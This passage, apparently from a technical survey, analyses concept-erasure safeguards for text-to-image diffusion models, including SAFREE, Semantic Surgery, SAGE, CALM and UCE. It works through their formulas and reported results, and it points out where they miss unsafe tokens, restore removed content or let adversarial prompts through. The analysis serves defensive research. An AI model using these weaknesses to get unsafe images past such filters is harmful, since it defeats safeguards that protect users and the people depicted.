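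The two reported values are also inconsistent under the published formula. The pooled value can't exceed the sum of the seven separate values plus 6, because the differences between seven category means span at most six dimensions. With a value of 22 for each category, the limit is 160. Even 210 random directions in 768 dimensions would give only about 182. Perhaps the researchers used a different formula or different preprocessing for one of the values.

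Effective rank also counts harmless differences between the terms. "Tax evasion" and "religious hatred" differ in topic as well as in the kind of harm, and a filter doesn't need to delete tax or religion. Subtracting the embedding of a matched harmless term, such as the "tax filing" that Park and colleagues pair with "tax evasion", would cancel much of the difference in topic. The effective rank of the resulting vectors would be a better estimate of how many directions a filter has to remove.

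### What a larger removal does to harmless terms

To test selectivity, Park and colleagues deleted a pooled unsafe subspace from the embeddings of terms and scaled the results back to length 1. They measured how far each term moved, and also whether it kept its neighbours, the ten vocabulary words with the most similar embeddings. If N is the set of neighbours before deletion and N′ the set afterward, the score is

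neighbour preservation = (sum of cosines for words in both N and N′) / (sum of cosines for words in N)

using the cosines from before deletion. Losing a close neighbour therefore costs more than losing a distant one. With three neighbours at cosines of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.3, losing the last gives a score of 0.85, whereas losing the first gives 0.55.

Safety-adjacent terms changed less than unsafe ones but more than general ones. At higher ranks, safety-adjacent terms lost more of their similarity and neighbours, and general terms began to lose some too. T5 and OpenCLIP gave broadly similar results, although T5 preserved less in absolute terms.

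Some of this damage would occur even if harmless and unsafe terms had no meaning in common. When a subspace of rank k is removed, a vector unrelated to it loses k/768 of its squared length on average, because the subspace takes up that share of the dimensions. At rank 16 the loss is 2%, and the cosine between the vector before and after removal is 0.99. At rank 187 the loss is 24% and the cosine is 0.87.

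Deleting the pooled subspace probably also removes much of the common component. Neither effect easily explains why safety-adjacent terms lost more than general ones, so that difference is the better evidence that removal damages meanings close to unsafe ones.

The effect of deleting a subspace depends on how it is built as well as on its rank. In another comparison, Park and colleagues kept the rank at 16 but built the subspace from differences between unsafe terms and their harmless counterparts. Deleting it disturbed harmless terms less than deleting a subspace built from the unsafe terms alone.

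### Averaging directions or spanning them

A safeguard can combine several unsafe directions by deleting either their average or the whole subspace they span. If seven categories have directions at right angles to one another, deleting the average direction removes only a seventh of each category's component along its own direction. Deleting the span removes all seven components completely, but also everything else that lies in those seven dimensions.

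Xiang, Hong and colleagues (2026), in *When Safety Collides*, found a similar loss of coverage in generated images. They used Safe Latent Diffusion, a safeguard that steers the denoiser's noise prediction away from the prediction for a list of harmful keywords, without changing the prompt's embedding. They varied the keywords and measured what share of the images from Stable Diffusion v1.5 were harmful.

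| Keywords to steer away from | Sexual prompts | Violent prompts |
|---|---|---|
| None | 67.2% | 52.8% |
| Sexual content | 3.2% | 26.4% |
| Violence | 59.4% | 6.2% |
| Hate | 72.4% | 34.6% |
| Illegal activity | 64.6% | 18.6% |
| Hate and sexual content | 5.8% | 20.4% |
| All categories | 48.8% | 13.6% |

For sexual prompts, 48.8% of the images were still harmful when the keywords covered every category, compared with 3.2% when only the sexual keywords were used. Xiang and colleagues attribute this to directions that partly cancel each other. The word "nudity" may also have less effect on the embedding when the encoder processes it as part of a long list.

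The results were different for violent prompts, where every keyword list helped, even the one for sexual content. Either the categories share something that matters for violence, or any kind of steering disrupts violent scenes. Steering with a random direction or a list of harmless keywords would help tell these explanations apart.

Xiang and colleagues propose choosing the single unsafe category that best matches the image as it forms. Park and colleagues added this step to Safe Latent Diffusion, which blends its keywords into one direction, and to SAFREE, the projection method of Yoon and colleagues. On Ring-A-Bell's prompts with Stable Diffusion v1.4, the share of attacks that produced nudity fell from 64.6% to 48.1% for Safe Latent Diffusion but rose from 27.8% to 72.2% for SAFREE.

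One explanation is geometric. Removing a span that includes the sexual directions removes them, whatever else the span includes, so narrowing the span to one category can only reduce its coverage. If the method picks the wrong category for a disguised prompt, it leaves the sexual directions in place.

*InGuard* (2026) describes a compromise in which a predicted label selects the subspace. It pools 13 terms for pornography into one subspace, and does the same for gore, because any term in these categories may be relevant to a prompt. Each protected fictional character gets its own subspace because deleting one character should not disturb the others.

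### Several prototypes for one broad concept

Nudity and other sexual content may themselves need more than one direction. Cai, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Prototype-Guided Concept Erasure in Diffusion Models*, represent a broad concept by several concept prototypes, each of which stands for one typical form of it. They find the prototypes from images:

1. They write 400 prompts that contain the concept, each with a counterpart that keeps the setting but omits it. For example, "artistic nude silhouette" becomes "casual clothing".
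2. They generate four images from each prompt, encode them with CLIP's image encoder and subtract every counterpart's embedding from every original's. This gives 16 differences for each pair of prompts, or 6,400 in all.
3. They sort the differences into groups with k-means clustering and take the average of each group as a prototype.
4. For each prototype, they learn a short sequence of artificial token embeddings whose pooled embedding points the same way.

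With a single group, the prototype would be the average difference over all matched pairs, so the one-direction approach is a special case of this method. Cai and colleagues use one prototype for an artistic style, two for a fictional character and 16 for each unsafe category. For each prompt, they select the most similar prototype and steer the noise prediction away from it. If no prototype is similar enough, they leave the prediction unchanged.

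Cai and colleagues looked up the vocabulary words closest to each of the 16 sexual prototypes to see what they represent. Four represent explicit female nudity, three lingerie and swimwear, two male bodies, and four artistic styles, including sculpture and black-and-white photography. The last three are a mix of pin-up pictures, the names of particular people, and one group that they label as noise. Explicit nudity alone therefore took up several prototypes, but k-means produces as many groups as the user asks for, even when the data form a single cloud, so the number 16 doesn't show how many distinct groups the sexual content forms.

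Dividing the concept into prototypes also doesn't separate it from harmless subjects. The words closest to the sexual prototypes include "swimmer", "wrestlers", "hikers" and "sculpted". Five of the 16 prototypes for illegal activity concern graffiti and painted walls, with "mural" among the closest words. Cai and colleagues suggest that web captions often treat graffiti as a crime. A prompt for a commissioned mural could match one of these prototypes.

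The method strongly suppressed sexual content in generated images. The table gives the share of images generated from the I2P prompts that an automatic detector flagged as inappropriate. The last column is the Fréchet Inception Distance (FID), which here measures how much a method's images differ as a group from those of the original generator. Lower is better in every column.

| Method | Sexual prompts | All seven categories | FID |
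|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion v1.4 | 54.5% | 35.6% | – |
| SAFREE | 5.3% | 8.8% | 36.3 |
| TRCE | 1.7% | 5.7% | 48.7 |
| Prototypes | 1.7% | 5.2% | 45.1 |

TRCE, which changes the generator's weights and doesn't use these prototypes, did equally well on sexual prompts, so high coverage of sexual content doesn't require several prototypes. Using several prototypes resulted in fewer flagged images than SAFREE's projection but also changed the generator's output more, so higher coverage again came with lower selectivity.

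Cai and colleagues tested the effect of the number of prototypes more directly by varying it from 1 to 128. For sexual content, a nudity detector flagged fewer images as the number rose from 1 to 16, but the images also matched their prompts less well. Beyond 16, the match to prompts largely recovered and nudity remained strongly suppressed. The results for shocking content were similar.

These results favour several directions over one, even within a single category. But if the similarity threshold stayed the same, adding prototypes would make a prompt more likely to match at least one of them. The method would then edit more prompts, which could reduce both nudity and how closely the images follow their prompts, even if the extra prototypes captured no new kinds of content. Adjusting the threshold so that the method edits the same share of prompts however many prototypes it uses would remove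 this difference.

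## Deciding which prompts and words to edit

Removing more directions catches more unsafe content but also changes more harmless prompts. A gate limits this cost by deciding whether to edit a prompt at all. In its simplest form, the filter leaves an embedding alone unless

overlap > c̄ + m

where c̄ is the average overlap of harmless prompts and m is a safety margin. A harmless prompt below this threshold loses nothing, whereas orthogonal removal without a gate would do damage of length |c|.

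The gate sends harmless prompts to the filter if they cross the threshold, and some kinds of harmless prompt cross it more often than others. Suppose that 950 of 1,000 harmless prompts describe everyday scenes and 50 describe bathing or medical care. If the gate wrongly sends one everyday prompt and 15 of the others to the filter, its overall error rate is 1.6%, but its error rate on the bathing and medical prompts is 30%.

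A gate can also restrict the edit to certain words in a prompt. In "a nude man beside a marble fireplace", only "nude" would need editing if its meaning stayed in its own token embedding.

### How SAFREE selects and edits tokens

SAFREE, which Yoon and colleagues published in 2024, is an early example of a gate on individual tokens. It works in five steps:

1. The operator lists unsafe phrases, such as "Sexual Acts" and "Pornography" for nudity. Their embeddings span the unsafe subspace, and P_C is the matrix, given earlier, that projects onto it.
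2. For each token i, SAFREE averages the embeddings of all the other tokens. It then computes dᵢ, the length of the part of this average that lies outside the unsafe subspace. If leaving out a token increases this distance, the token was probably pulling the prompt toward the subspace.
3. It flags token i if dᵢ is more than 1% above the mean of the other tokens' distances.
4. It replaces each flagged embedding p with P_I(I − P_C)p. The factor I − P_C removes the unsafe part. P_I then projects the result onto the span of the averages from step 2, which Yoon and colleagues call the input space, to keep it close to the original prompt.
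5. It uses the edited embeddings for only some of the denoising steps. The number of steps is 10 · sigmoid(1 − cos), rounded, where sigmoid(x) = 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ) and cos is the cosine between the prompt's embeddings before and after projection.

SAFREE also adjusts features inside the denoiser, a safeguard separate from the text edit. The following points apply to the published formulas, which software may not follow exactly.

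### A threshold that compares tokens with one another

The 1% threshold doesn't measure how unsafe a prompt is, because it only compares the prompt's tokens with each other. Suppose a harmless prompt has six tokens whose parts outside the unsafe subspace all point the same way. Five of these parts have length 1 and the sixth has length 0.9. Leaving out the sixth token gives a distance of 1, and leaving out any other gives 0.98. The first distance is about 2% larger, so SAFREE flags the sixth token.

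In this arrangement, a token needs to be only about 5% shorter than the others to exceed the threshold. In a prompt of 51 tokens, it needs to be about 50% shorter, because each token has less influence on the average. Short harmless prompts are therefore likely to contain flagged tokens, while a single unsafe word in a long prompt may not be flagged.

A token can cross the threshold without having any unsafe component. Suppose five tokens have the embedding (1, 0) and one has (0, 1), with both coordinates outside the unsafe subspace. Leaving out the odd token gives a distance of 1, compared with about 0.82 when any other token is left out, so SAFREE flags it just for being different from the others. This mistake is harmless because there is nothing to remove. But a wrongly flagged word such as "bathing", which does overlap with nudity, can lose part of its meaning.

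The opposite error occurs when every word is equally unsafe. All the distances are then equal, so none is 1% above the average of the others, and SAFREE edits nothing. Yoon and colleagues found that the distance from the nudity subspace differed between everyday captions and adversarial prompts. A gate could use that distance directly, but SAFREE divides each token's distance by the average of the others, which removes differences in overall distance between prompts.

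The description is also unclear about whether SAFREE reruns the encoder after masking a word. If it only omits the word's output vector from the average, later vectors still contain some of the word's meaning, which makes an unsafe word harder to identify.

### How the second projection restores unsafe content

In step 4, the first projection removes the unsafe part of a token's embedding, and the second, which returns the result to the input space, can put some of it back. Suppose the unsafe direction is v = (1, 0) and the input space is the line through the origin and (0.6, 0.8). Removing the unsafe part of the token embedding (0.6, 0.8) leaves (0, 0.8). Projecting this back onto the line gives (0.384, 0.512), so the unsafe coordinate rises from 0 to 0.384.

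A general formula shows how much returns. If step 2 averages the encoder's original output vectors, the input space is the span of the prompt's own token embeddings. For a token p in that space and a single unsafe direction v, the component along v after both projections is

(p · v)(1 − q), where q = |P_I v|²

Here q is the share of v's squared length that lies in the input space. In the example q is 0.36, so 64% of the unsafe component returns. The removal is complete only if v lies entirely in the input space.

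For a random direction, q would average N/768 for a prompt of N tokens, or about 1% for ten tokens. A prompt that names the concept should have a larger q, because q is at least the square of any token's overlap with v. SAFREE may therefore remove a larger share of the component from explicit prompts than from harmless ones. This would make the edits more selective but leave some of the concept in prompts that express it indirectly.

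Alternating the two projections repeatedly would converge on a vector that satisfies both conditions. In the two-dimensional example, that vector is zero, because no other vector on the line is at right angles to v. Removing the concept completely can therefore be incompatible with staying close to the prompt.

### Why SAFREE always edits at least five steps

Yoon and colleagues intend the number of edited steps to adapt to the prompt, so that harmless prompts produce nearly the same image as before. The formula gives little room for this:

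| Cosine between the original and projected embeddings | Denoising steps that use the edit |
|---|---|
| 1 | 5 |
| 0.5 | 6 |
| 0 | 7 |
| −1 | 9 |

If the projection leaves the embedding unchanged, using it for five steps does no harm. But a harmless prompt with one slightly altered word also gets five edited steps, while a prompt that the projection has turned by 90° gets only seven. If the steps are counted from the start of generation, the edit applies when the text has the most influence on the picture. Subtracting 5 from the formula would let the number of edited steps reach zero.

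In Yoon and colleagues' own comparison, adding the step rule improved FID only slightly, from 36.5 to 36.1, and raised the success rate of one set of adversarial prompts from 41.7% to 46.1%.

### Semantic Surgery's rule for whole prompts

Semantic Surgery, the method of Xiong and colleagues, puts the gate on the whole prompt. It uses a sigmoid to convert the prompt's overlap with Δ, the concept's table of token embeddings minus the empty prompt's, into the score between 0 and 1 described earlier. If the score is below 0.5, the prompt stays as it is. Otherwise the method subtracts

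score × Δ

from the entire table. A score of 0.5 corresponds to an overlap exactly at the threshold β, so the edit jumps from nothing to half of Δ at that point.

The invented three-coordinate space from earlier shows how this works. Its coordinates are the common component, nudity and everything else, and Δ is (−0.2, 0.6, 0). With the nudity threshold of −0.06:

- The harmless prompt (0.8, 0, 0.6) has an overlap of −0.25 and a score of about 0.0001, so it stays unchanged.
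- The prompt with some nudity, (0.8, 0.3, 0.52), has an overlap of 0.03 and a score of 0.99. Subtracting 0.99Δ gives about (1.00, −0.29, 0.52).

Orthogonal removal would barely help with the second prompt. The prompt's overlap with Δ is close to zero because the nudity and the negative baseline nearly cancel, so deleting the component along Δ only lowers the nudity coordinate from 0.30 to 0.27. Semantic Surgery avoids this problem by comparing the overlap with a negative threshold.

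But in this example it also subtracts too much. The prompt contains half as much nudity as the word "nude" alone, so subtracting half of Δ would give (0.90, 0, 0.52), with no nudity left. The score of 0.99 means that nudity is almost certainly present, but it doesn't measure the amount, which is s in the model e = h + sv. The sigmoid doesn't estimate s well when the concept's strength varies from prompt to prompt.

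Xiong and colleagues acknowledge a band of uncertain overlaps around the threshold β. The score is within 0.05 of 0 or 1 only if the overlap is at least 0.06 from β. Whether most prompts fall outside this band depends on how well the overlaps separate, discussed in the earlier section on baselines.

They also varied the score needed to trigger an edit. They erased ten kinds of object, one at a time, and checked the generated images with an object detector. The middle column of results covers prompts that described the erased object in other words.

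| Score needed | Equivalent overlap | Erased object still detected | Other objects detected |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | −0.06 | 24.2% | 88.4% |
| 0.5 | −0.12 | 6.4% | 87.4% |
| 0.05 | −0.18 | 3.5% | 84.9% |

The strict gate missed many indirect descriptions, while the lenient one did more damage to other objects. The added damage is modest partly because the extra prompts that the lenient gate edits score below 0.5, so the edit removes less than half of Δ from them. The other objects were also ordinary categories such as cats and airplanes, whereas a nudity gate has to distinguish nudity from more similar concepts such as swimwear, where lowering the threshold might do more damage.

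### Removing several concepts without subtracting twice

Subtracting the vectors for "gull" and "sparrow" separately, as in the earlier example, can remove too much. Suppose an invented space has coordinates for "bird", "gull" and "sparrow", and the concept vectors are (1, 1, 0) for a gull and (1, 0, 1) for a sparrow. A prompt with both birds has the embedding (1, 1, 1), because the shared meaning "bird" is counted only once. Subtracting both vectors removes "bird" twice and gives (−1, 0, 0), whose "bird" coordinate is lower than the 0 of a prompt with no birds.

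Xiong and colleagues instead use a single joint phrase that lists every concept scoring at least 0.5, and they scale its vector by the highest individual score. If "gull, sparrow" has the vector (1, 1, 1), subtracting it once leaves (0, 0, 0), as intended. This assumes that the list's vector includes the shared meaning only once, as the prompt's vector does.

In one example, subtracting a single joint vector for "dog" and "cat" from "dog and cat playing together" produced a clear picture of children playing together. Subtracting the two concepts separately degraded the image.

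Joint encoding matters especially for nudity, because the filter uses four related terms: "nude", "naked", "sexual" and "erotic". Subtracting each term separately could remove nudity almost four times over. However, the terms are so similar that a prompt containing only "nude" may trigger all of them. The joint vector would then include sexual meaning that the prompt didn't have.

### SAGE's classifier and soft blending

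SAGE, the editing component of *InGuard*, uses one gate to select prompts and another to select words. To select prompts, a small neural network grades the average of the prompt's token embeddings from 0 to 5 for pornography and for gore. It also checks for five protected fictional characters. The system blocks the most severe prompts, and SAGE edits any other prompt that has a pornography grade of at least 3, a gore grade of at least 2 or a protected character. The rest keep their original embeddings.

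A prompt for a classical nude may overlap with the nudity direction as much as a pornographic prompt does, but training labels can give the two different grades, which lets an operator treat them differently. The classifiers for five image generators had false-alarm rates of 3.8% to 6.6% on benign test prompts, including some written to resemble risky ones. The training and test prompts came from the same procedure, so the rates may differ on prompts written by real users.

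For a risky prompt, SAGE first selects the unsafe subspace from the prompt's grades. Any grade above zero counts, so a prompt flagged for gore with a pornography grade of only 1 also loses its components along the 13 pornography directions.

It then replaces each word in turn, encodes the changed prompt again, and measures the distance from the unsafe subspace. Let rᵢ be the distance for word i divided by the average distance for the others. SAFREE would make no edit below a ratio of 1 + α and a full edit above it, where α is 0.01. SAGE uses a blend:

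new embedding = (1 − g)p + g(I − P_C)P_I p

g = sigmoid((rᵢ − 1 − α) / τ)

The width τ takes one value above the threshold and another below it. The projections follow the reverse of SAFREE's order, with the unsafe part removed last. A full edit therefore leaves nothing in the unsafe subspace, although the result may lie outside the input space. A partial edit, where g is less than 1, leaves some of the unsafe component.

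Suppose α is 0.01, and τ is 0.005 for words above the threshold and 0.01 for words below it. A word with a ratio of 1.02 gets 88% of the full edit, and one exactly at the threshold gets 50%. An average word, with a ratio of 1, gets 27%. Soft blending avoids a sudden jump but partly edits ordinary words in any prompt that reaches SAGE. Increasing τ below the threshold edits these words more, as *InGuard* acknowledges. The blend helps with uniformly unsafe prompts, because every word gets a partial edit instead of none.

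The ratio still measures each word only relative to the other words. This matters less for SAGE than for SAFREE because the classifier has already evaluated the whole prompt.

The developers compared the two methods on prompts the classifier had flagged. In the table, "made safe" is the share of originally unsafe images that a vision-language model judged safe after the edit. "Disturbed" is the share of safe samples (those with a safe prompt and a safe original image) whose meaning the edit changed.

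| Generator | Made safe: SAFREE | Made safe: SAGE | Disturbed: SAFREE | Disturbed: SAGE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Z-Image-Turbo | 49.2% | 67.0% | 4.8% | 1.6% |
| Qwen-Image-2512 | 46.7% | 55.9% | 4.9% | 3.2% |
| HunyuanImage-2.1 | 21.4% | 29.9% | 8.6% | 7.5% |
| FLUX.2-klein-base-9B | 58.2% | 67.6% | 10.0% | 4.9% |
| InternVL-U | 29.2% | 54.1% | 2.6% | 1.2% |

SAGE did better on both measures with every generator, but between a third and 70% of the unsafe images remained unsafe. InGuard therefore adds a detector that can stop generation partway.

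The comparison doesn't show which change helped. SAGE selects its subspace from the grades, reverses the projections, blends the edits, and applies them at every denoising step. Its α can also vary by generator and kind of content. Testing these changes one at a time would separate their effects.

The low disturbance rates could also make SAGE look more selective than it is. The rate appears to be the share of all flagged prompts that are disturbed, and most flagged prompts should be risky. If 5% of the flagged prompts were harmless, a disturbance rate of 1.6% would mean that about a third of those harmless prompts had changed. The share of wrongly flagged prompts that change would measure SAGE's selectivity more directly.

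### Whether to edit words or the whole prompt

A gate that edits individual words can miss some of the vectors that contain the concept. In *CE-SDWV*, Tu, Feng and colleagues (2025) added "naked" to a prompt, and the attention maps for "smile" and the end token changed because both vectors had taken in information from the new word. When they removed the vector for "naked" after encoding, Stable Diffusion v1.4 still generated sexual content.

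This example shows that the leak can affect the image, but not how often it does. Yoon and colleagues found a result consistent with a wider problem. When they replaced flagged tokens with an empty embedding, which removes everything in those vectors, 43% of one set of adversarial prompts still succeeded. The concept may have survived in the other vectors, or the threshold may have missed some unsafe tokens.

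SAGE encodes the prompt again to score each word, but the embeddings it edits come from the original prompt and still contain the leaked information. It also leaves padding and other structural tokens unchanged, and those after the prompt may contain the concept too.

Tu and colleagues edit every token of every prompt. They use a language model to write a list of words related to the concept and sentences that contain them. They collect the embeddings of the relevant words and end tokens in a matrix and keep its leading singular components. For each token in a new prompt, they append its embedding to this matrix, set the leading components of the enlarged matrix to zero, and take the edited embedding from the result. If adding one token barely changes the components, as they report, this is nearly the same as projecting out a fixed subspace orthogonally.

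The four methods differ in both decisions:

| Method | Prompts it edits | Vectors it edits |
|---|---|---|
| SAFREE | Any prompt with a flagged token | Flagged tokens |
| SAGE | Prompts that a classifier grades as risky | The user's words, each by a different amount |
| Semantic Surgery | Prompts whose overlap reaches a threshold | The whole table |
| CE-SDWV | Every prompt | Every token |

Editing the whole prompt is less selective because the other words may overlap with the unsafe direction through their own harmless meaning. Suppose a prompt contains "nude" and five other words, each with a component of 0.2 along the nudity direction. If 0.15 of each component leaked from "nude" and 0.05 is the word's own baseline, editing only "nude" leaves a total of 0.75 of leaked nudity in the other words. Orthogonal removal from all six would delete that, along with 0.25 of harmless meaning. If the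 proportions are reversed, editing only "nude" leaves 0.25 of leaked nudity, while editing all six removes 0.75 of harmless meaning. The overlap is 0.2 per word in both cases, so it isn't enough to determine which choice is better.

Encoding the prompt with and without "nude" would distinguish the cases. Whatever disappears from the other words' vectors when "nude" is removed came from that word, and the rest is their baseline. SAGE already encodes such variants to score the words, so it could reuse them for this comparison.

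Tu and colleagues found that, in their own images, the edit led the generator to produce poorer detail in content unrelated to the concept. They attribute this to embeddings that no longer suit the generator. Their subspace, like SAFER's, may contain much of the common component, since their description doesn't mention subtracting a mean. If so, deleting the subspace would disturb every prompt.

They add a repair step that adjusts the edited tokens until the denoiser's noise prediction is closer to the one for the original prompt. To avoid restoring the concept, they remove from each adjustment g its component in the unsafe subspace:

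g − gBBᵀ

where the columns of B are perpendicular unit vectors that span the subspace. This prevents the tokens from moving back along the deleted directions. But the original prompt's noise prediction includes the unsafe content, so the repair could still restore some of it through directions outside the subspace.

Semantic Surgery leaves most harmless prompts alone, but it edits every position in a prompt that passes its gate. It also subtracts Δ position by position, regardless of which word is at each position. Δ comes from a short phrase such as "nude", so its second row is the difference between the vectors for that word and an end token, and its later rows are differences between end or padding vectors. In "a marble statue of a nude man", the second position holds "a", so the method subtracts the row for "nude" from "a" and a padding row from "nude".

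This mismatch may matter less than it seems, because a short prompt's many end and padding vectors line up with similar rows of Δ. In Xiong and colleagues' tests, adversarial prompts succeeded much less often against this method than against SAFREE, though the two methods also differ in their gates and directions.

When a single word carries the unsafe meaning, deleting it from the text before encoding avoids both problems, because the remaining words would contain no leaked nudity and would keep their own baselines. Yoon and colleagues object that removing or replacing tokens can make a prompt less coherent and lower image quality. Deletion also fails when the concept comes from a combination of words or from an adversarial string with no obvious unsafe term.

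## Choosing where an edited embedding should go

Even a filter that edits only the right words must choose what to replace their embeddings with. If the concept direction v is computed from pairs of prompts about nude and clothed people, orthogonal removal deletes "clothed" along with "nude". For example, a prompt for a nude man in an office might have a component of 0.3 along v, and a prompt for the same man in a suit might have −0.3. Removal would set both components to 0, where perhaps no ordinary prompt has an embedding.

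Setting the component to −0.3 would work better for this man, but the right destination depends on the rest of the prompt, since a swimmer needs a swimsuit and a marble figure may need carved drapery. Researchers have tried moving the embedding toward a harmless counterpart, moving the unsafe meaning while holding a list of harmless ones fixed, and retraining the encoder to produce a different embedding.

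### CALM's matched pairs and routing

CALM, the safeguard that Park and colleagues propose, moves embeddings toward harmless counterparts. It stores 210 pairs of terms, 30 for each of seven unsafe categories. ChatGPT generated the terms from one request per category, and nobody revised them. Many pairs differ in much more than the unsafe attribute. For example, CALM pairs "shooting" with "photography", "hanging" with "hammock" and "nudity" with "portrait".

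The lists for sexual content also seem to be misaligned by one place. Read in order, they pair "naked" with "biology" and "breasts" with "singing", but the more natural counterparts, "casual outfit" and "upper body", each appear one place earlier. The software may pair the terms differently.

CALM first decides which categories apply to a prompt. For a prompt with pooled embedding e and a pair with unsafe term uᵢ and harmless term bᵢ, it computes

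mᵢ = cos(e, uᵢ) − cos(e, bᵢ)

The common component raises both cosines, so it largely cancels in the difference. CALM then combines the 30 differences for a category into one score:

score = 0.1 · log[(1/30) Σ exp(mᵢ / 0.1)]

This "smooth maximum" lies between the average difference and the largest one. CALM routes the prompt to the categories with positive scores, up to the three highest. If no score is positive, it leaves generation unchanged.

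A harmless prompt can easily score above zero, because the smooth maximum exceeds the average whenever the differences vary. Suppose half of a harmless prompt's differences are +0.05 and half are −0.05. On average, the prompt is no closer to the unsafe terms than to the harmless ones, but its score is 0.012, so CALM routes it. This can happen in any of the seven categories.

How often this happens in practice is unknown. Park and colleagues publish the formula and every pair in their appendices, but they don't report a rate for harmless prompts. They could measure this rate by running the router on their own lists of general and safety-adjacent terms.

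### The nearest point on the safe side

For each routed category, CALM averages the differences between its unsafe and harmless terms and scales the result to length 1:

q ∝ (1/30) Σ (ûᵢ − b̂ᵢ)

The hats mark embeddings that CALM has scaled to length 1. Because q is a matched-pair direction, it depends only on the two groups' averages, so an error in the pairing would affect the routing but not q.

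The dot product of q with an embedding is positive when the embedding has a higher average cosine with the unsafe terms than with the harmless ones. The boundary between the two sides is where the averages are equal. CALM adds a margin of 0.05 and edits a token embedding x only if

q · x + 0.05|x| > 0

It replaces x with the closest point z for which q · z + 0.05|x| is at most zero. Any move from x to z has a part along q and a part at right angles to q. The part at right angles doesn't change q · z, so it would only make the move longer. The shortest move therefore has the form z = x − μq. Because q has length 1, q · z = q · x − μ, and the smallest μ that satisfies the condition is q · x + 0.05|x|. The edit is

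z = x − (q · x + 0.05|x|)q

Orthogonal removal would subtract only (q · x)q. The table shows how far each method moves a token, as a share of the token's length.

| Token's overlap with q | CALM | Orthogonal removal |
|---|---|---|
| −0.20 | 0 | 0.20 |
| −0.05 | 0 | 0.05 |
| 0 | 0.05 | 0 |
| 0.20 | 0.25 | 0.20 |

CALM leaves a token alone if it is well on the safe side, whereas orthogonal removal would pull it back toward the unsafe terms. But CALM edits a token with no overlap, and it moves a token with positive overlap farther than orthogonal removal does. For example, if "bathing" has a baseline overlap of 0.20, CALM lowers it to slightly below zero.

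The margin also means that the test hardly distinguishes between words. If the overlaps of unrelated tokens scatter around zero as random directions in 768 dimensions do, about 92% of them lie above −0.05. CALM would then edit nearly every word in a prompt it has routed, so its selectivity depends mostly on the routing. The edit to an unrelated word is small (the cosine between the original and edited embeddings is 0.999), but it shifts every token in the same direction.

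CALM's published formula makes no exception for the start token or the padding. Editing the padding helps remove meaning that has leaked there from other words. The start token has the same vector in every prompt, so for a given category CALM either always edits it or never does. Because this token receives most of the attention weight, editing it could change how much influence the other tokens have.

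The harmless terms determine the direction in which CALM moves an embedding, but the move stops just past the boundary. In the office example, CALM would take the nude man from 0.3 to −0.05, well short of the clothed man's −0.3. Where the embedding ends up also depends on q, which comes from pooled embeddings even though the edit applies to token embeddings. Park and colleagues do not specify whether their pooled embeddings include CLIP's final projection. If they do, the pooled and token embeddings would be in different coordinates.

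If a token is on the wrong side of several boundaries, CALM looks for the nearest point on the right side of all of them. With at most three boundaries, it can try every combination and keep the closest valid result. It ignores boundaries that the token has not crossed, so moving away from one category could push the token over the boundary of another.

### The correction during denoising

CALM applies the same pairs to the denoiser's noise predictions during the first 30% of the steps. Let r be the prediction for the edited prompt minus the prediction for an empty prompt, which is the part that classifier-free guidance amplifies. For each routed category, the denoiser also predicts the noise from the unsafe terms and from the harmless ones. The difference between these two predictions, scaled to length 1 at each location in the image, is g. At each location CALM subtracts

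3w · max(g · r, 0) · g

where w is the category's weight, and the weights of all routed categories add up to one. A cap keeps the total subtraction no longer than r itself.

When CALM routes a prompt to one category, w is 1, so the factor of 3 subtracts three times the component and reverses its sign. A component of 0.2|r| becomes −0.4|r|, which steers the image toward the harmless terms. When CALM routes a prompt to three categories, each weight is close to 1/3 because the scores are differences of cosines and lie close together. Each component then drops to about zero if the directions are unrelated. A harmless prompt wrongly routed to one category therefore gets a stronger correction for that category than a prompt routed to three.

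### Three edits of the same size

In the rank-16 comparison mentioned earlier, deleting the differences between unsafe and harmless terms disturbed harmless terms less than deleting a subspace of unsafe terms. Park and colleagues also tried a third edit of the same rank, which used only differences from the categories the router assigned to each term, and it preserved harmless terms best.

Subtracting a harmless term from an unsafe one cancels most of the common component, so deleting the differences leaves that component in place. This, rather than a better destination, may explain the advantage of the differences. Some of the gain from routing could also come from terms that the router left unedited.

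The comparison also omits how much unsafe meaning each edit removed. Deleting a random subspace of rank 16 would preserve harmless terms very well but would be useless as a filter. Plotting preservation against unsafe meaning removed would show whether routed differences are more selective.

### Holding a list of meanings fixed

CALM doesn't guarantee that any particular harmless meaning stays the same. Another family of methods does this with a preserve list, by editing the generator's weights instead of the prompt's embedding. Unified Concept Editing (UCE), a method from 2024, replaces W₀, the learned matrix that turns token embeddings into keys or values for cross-attention, with a matrix W for which the embedding t of the unwanted concept produces the keys and values of a harmless replacement, t*. It also tries to keep the keys and values of each preserved concept pⱼ as they were. It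 minimises

|Wt − W₀t*|² + Σ |Wpⱼ − W₀pⱼ|²

A formula gives the solution, so the edit takes seconds and needs no training. The change in the matrix is

D = W₀(t* − t)tᵀN⁻¹, where N = ttᵀ + Σ pⱼpⱼᵀ

Zhang, Cheng and colleagues, in *Closed-Form Concept Erasure via Double Projections*, show that this edit also changes the concepts it is supposed to preserve. For any embedding x, Dx points along W₀(t* − t), and its size depends on tᵀN⁻¹x. A preserved concept p therefore moves in proportion to its correlation with the target:

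|Dp| / |Dt| = |tᵀN⁻¹p| / (tᵀN⁻¹t)

If the target is t = (1, 0) and the two preserved concepts are (0.6, 0.8) and (0.8, −0.6), N is a diagonal matrix with entries 2 and 1. The target gets only 50% of the intended change, while the preserved concepts get 30% and 40% of it. The preserved concepts therefore move 60% and 80% as far as the target, which matches their cosines with it, 0.6 and 0.8.

This happens because three concepts share two dimensions. In 768 dimensions, an edit can satisfy every requirement exactly if the concepts are few and independent. But N then has no inverse, so software typically adds a small penalty on changes to the matrix to make N invertible. With that penalty, the preserved concepts again move to some extent.

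Zhang and colleagues instead require Dp to be zero for every concept on the list. Let t⊥ be the part of t at right angles to all the listed embeddings. Their edit is equivalent to

D = W₀(t* − t)t⊥ᵀ / |t⊥|²

A listed embedding has a dot product of 0 with t⊥, so its keys and values stay the same. The target has a dot product of |t⊥|² with t⊥, so it gets the full change. When only one concept is listed, this edit and the oblique removal described earlier use the same vector to measure the target.

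This restriction on the change is the second of the method's two projections. The first projects t onto the span of several harmless concepts to get t*. Because t* is the closest replacement in that span, the weights need to change less.

If the listed concepts span the target, as in the two-dimensional example, t⊥ is zero and the method can't erase anything. For a long list, Zhang and colleagues therefore protect only the directions that account for most of the list. The listed concepts can then move by an amount that depends on the largest direction left out.

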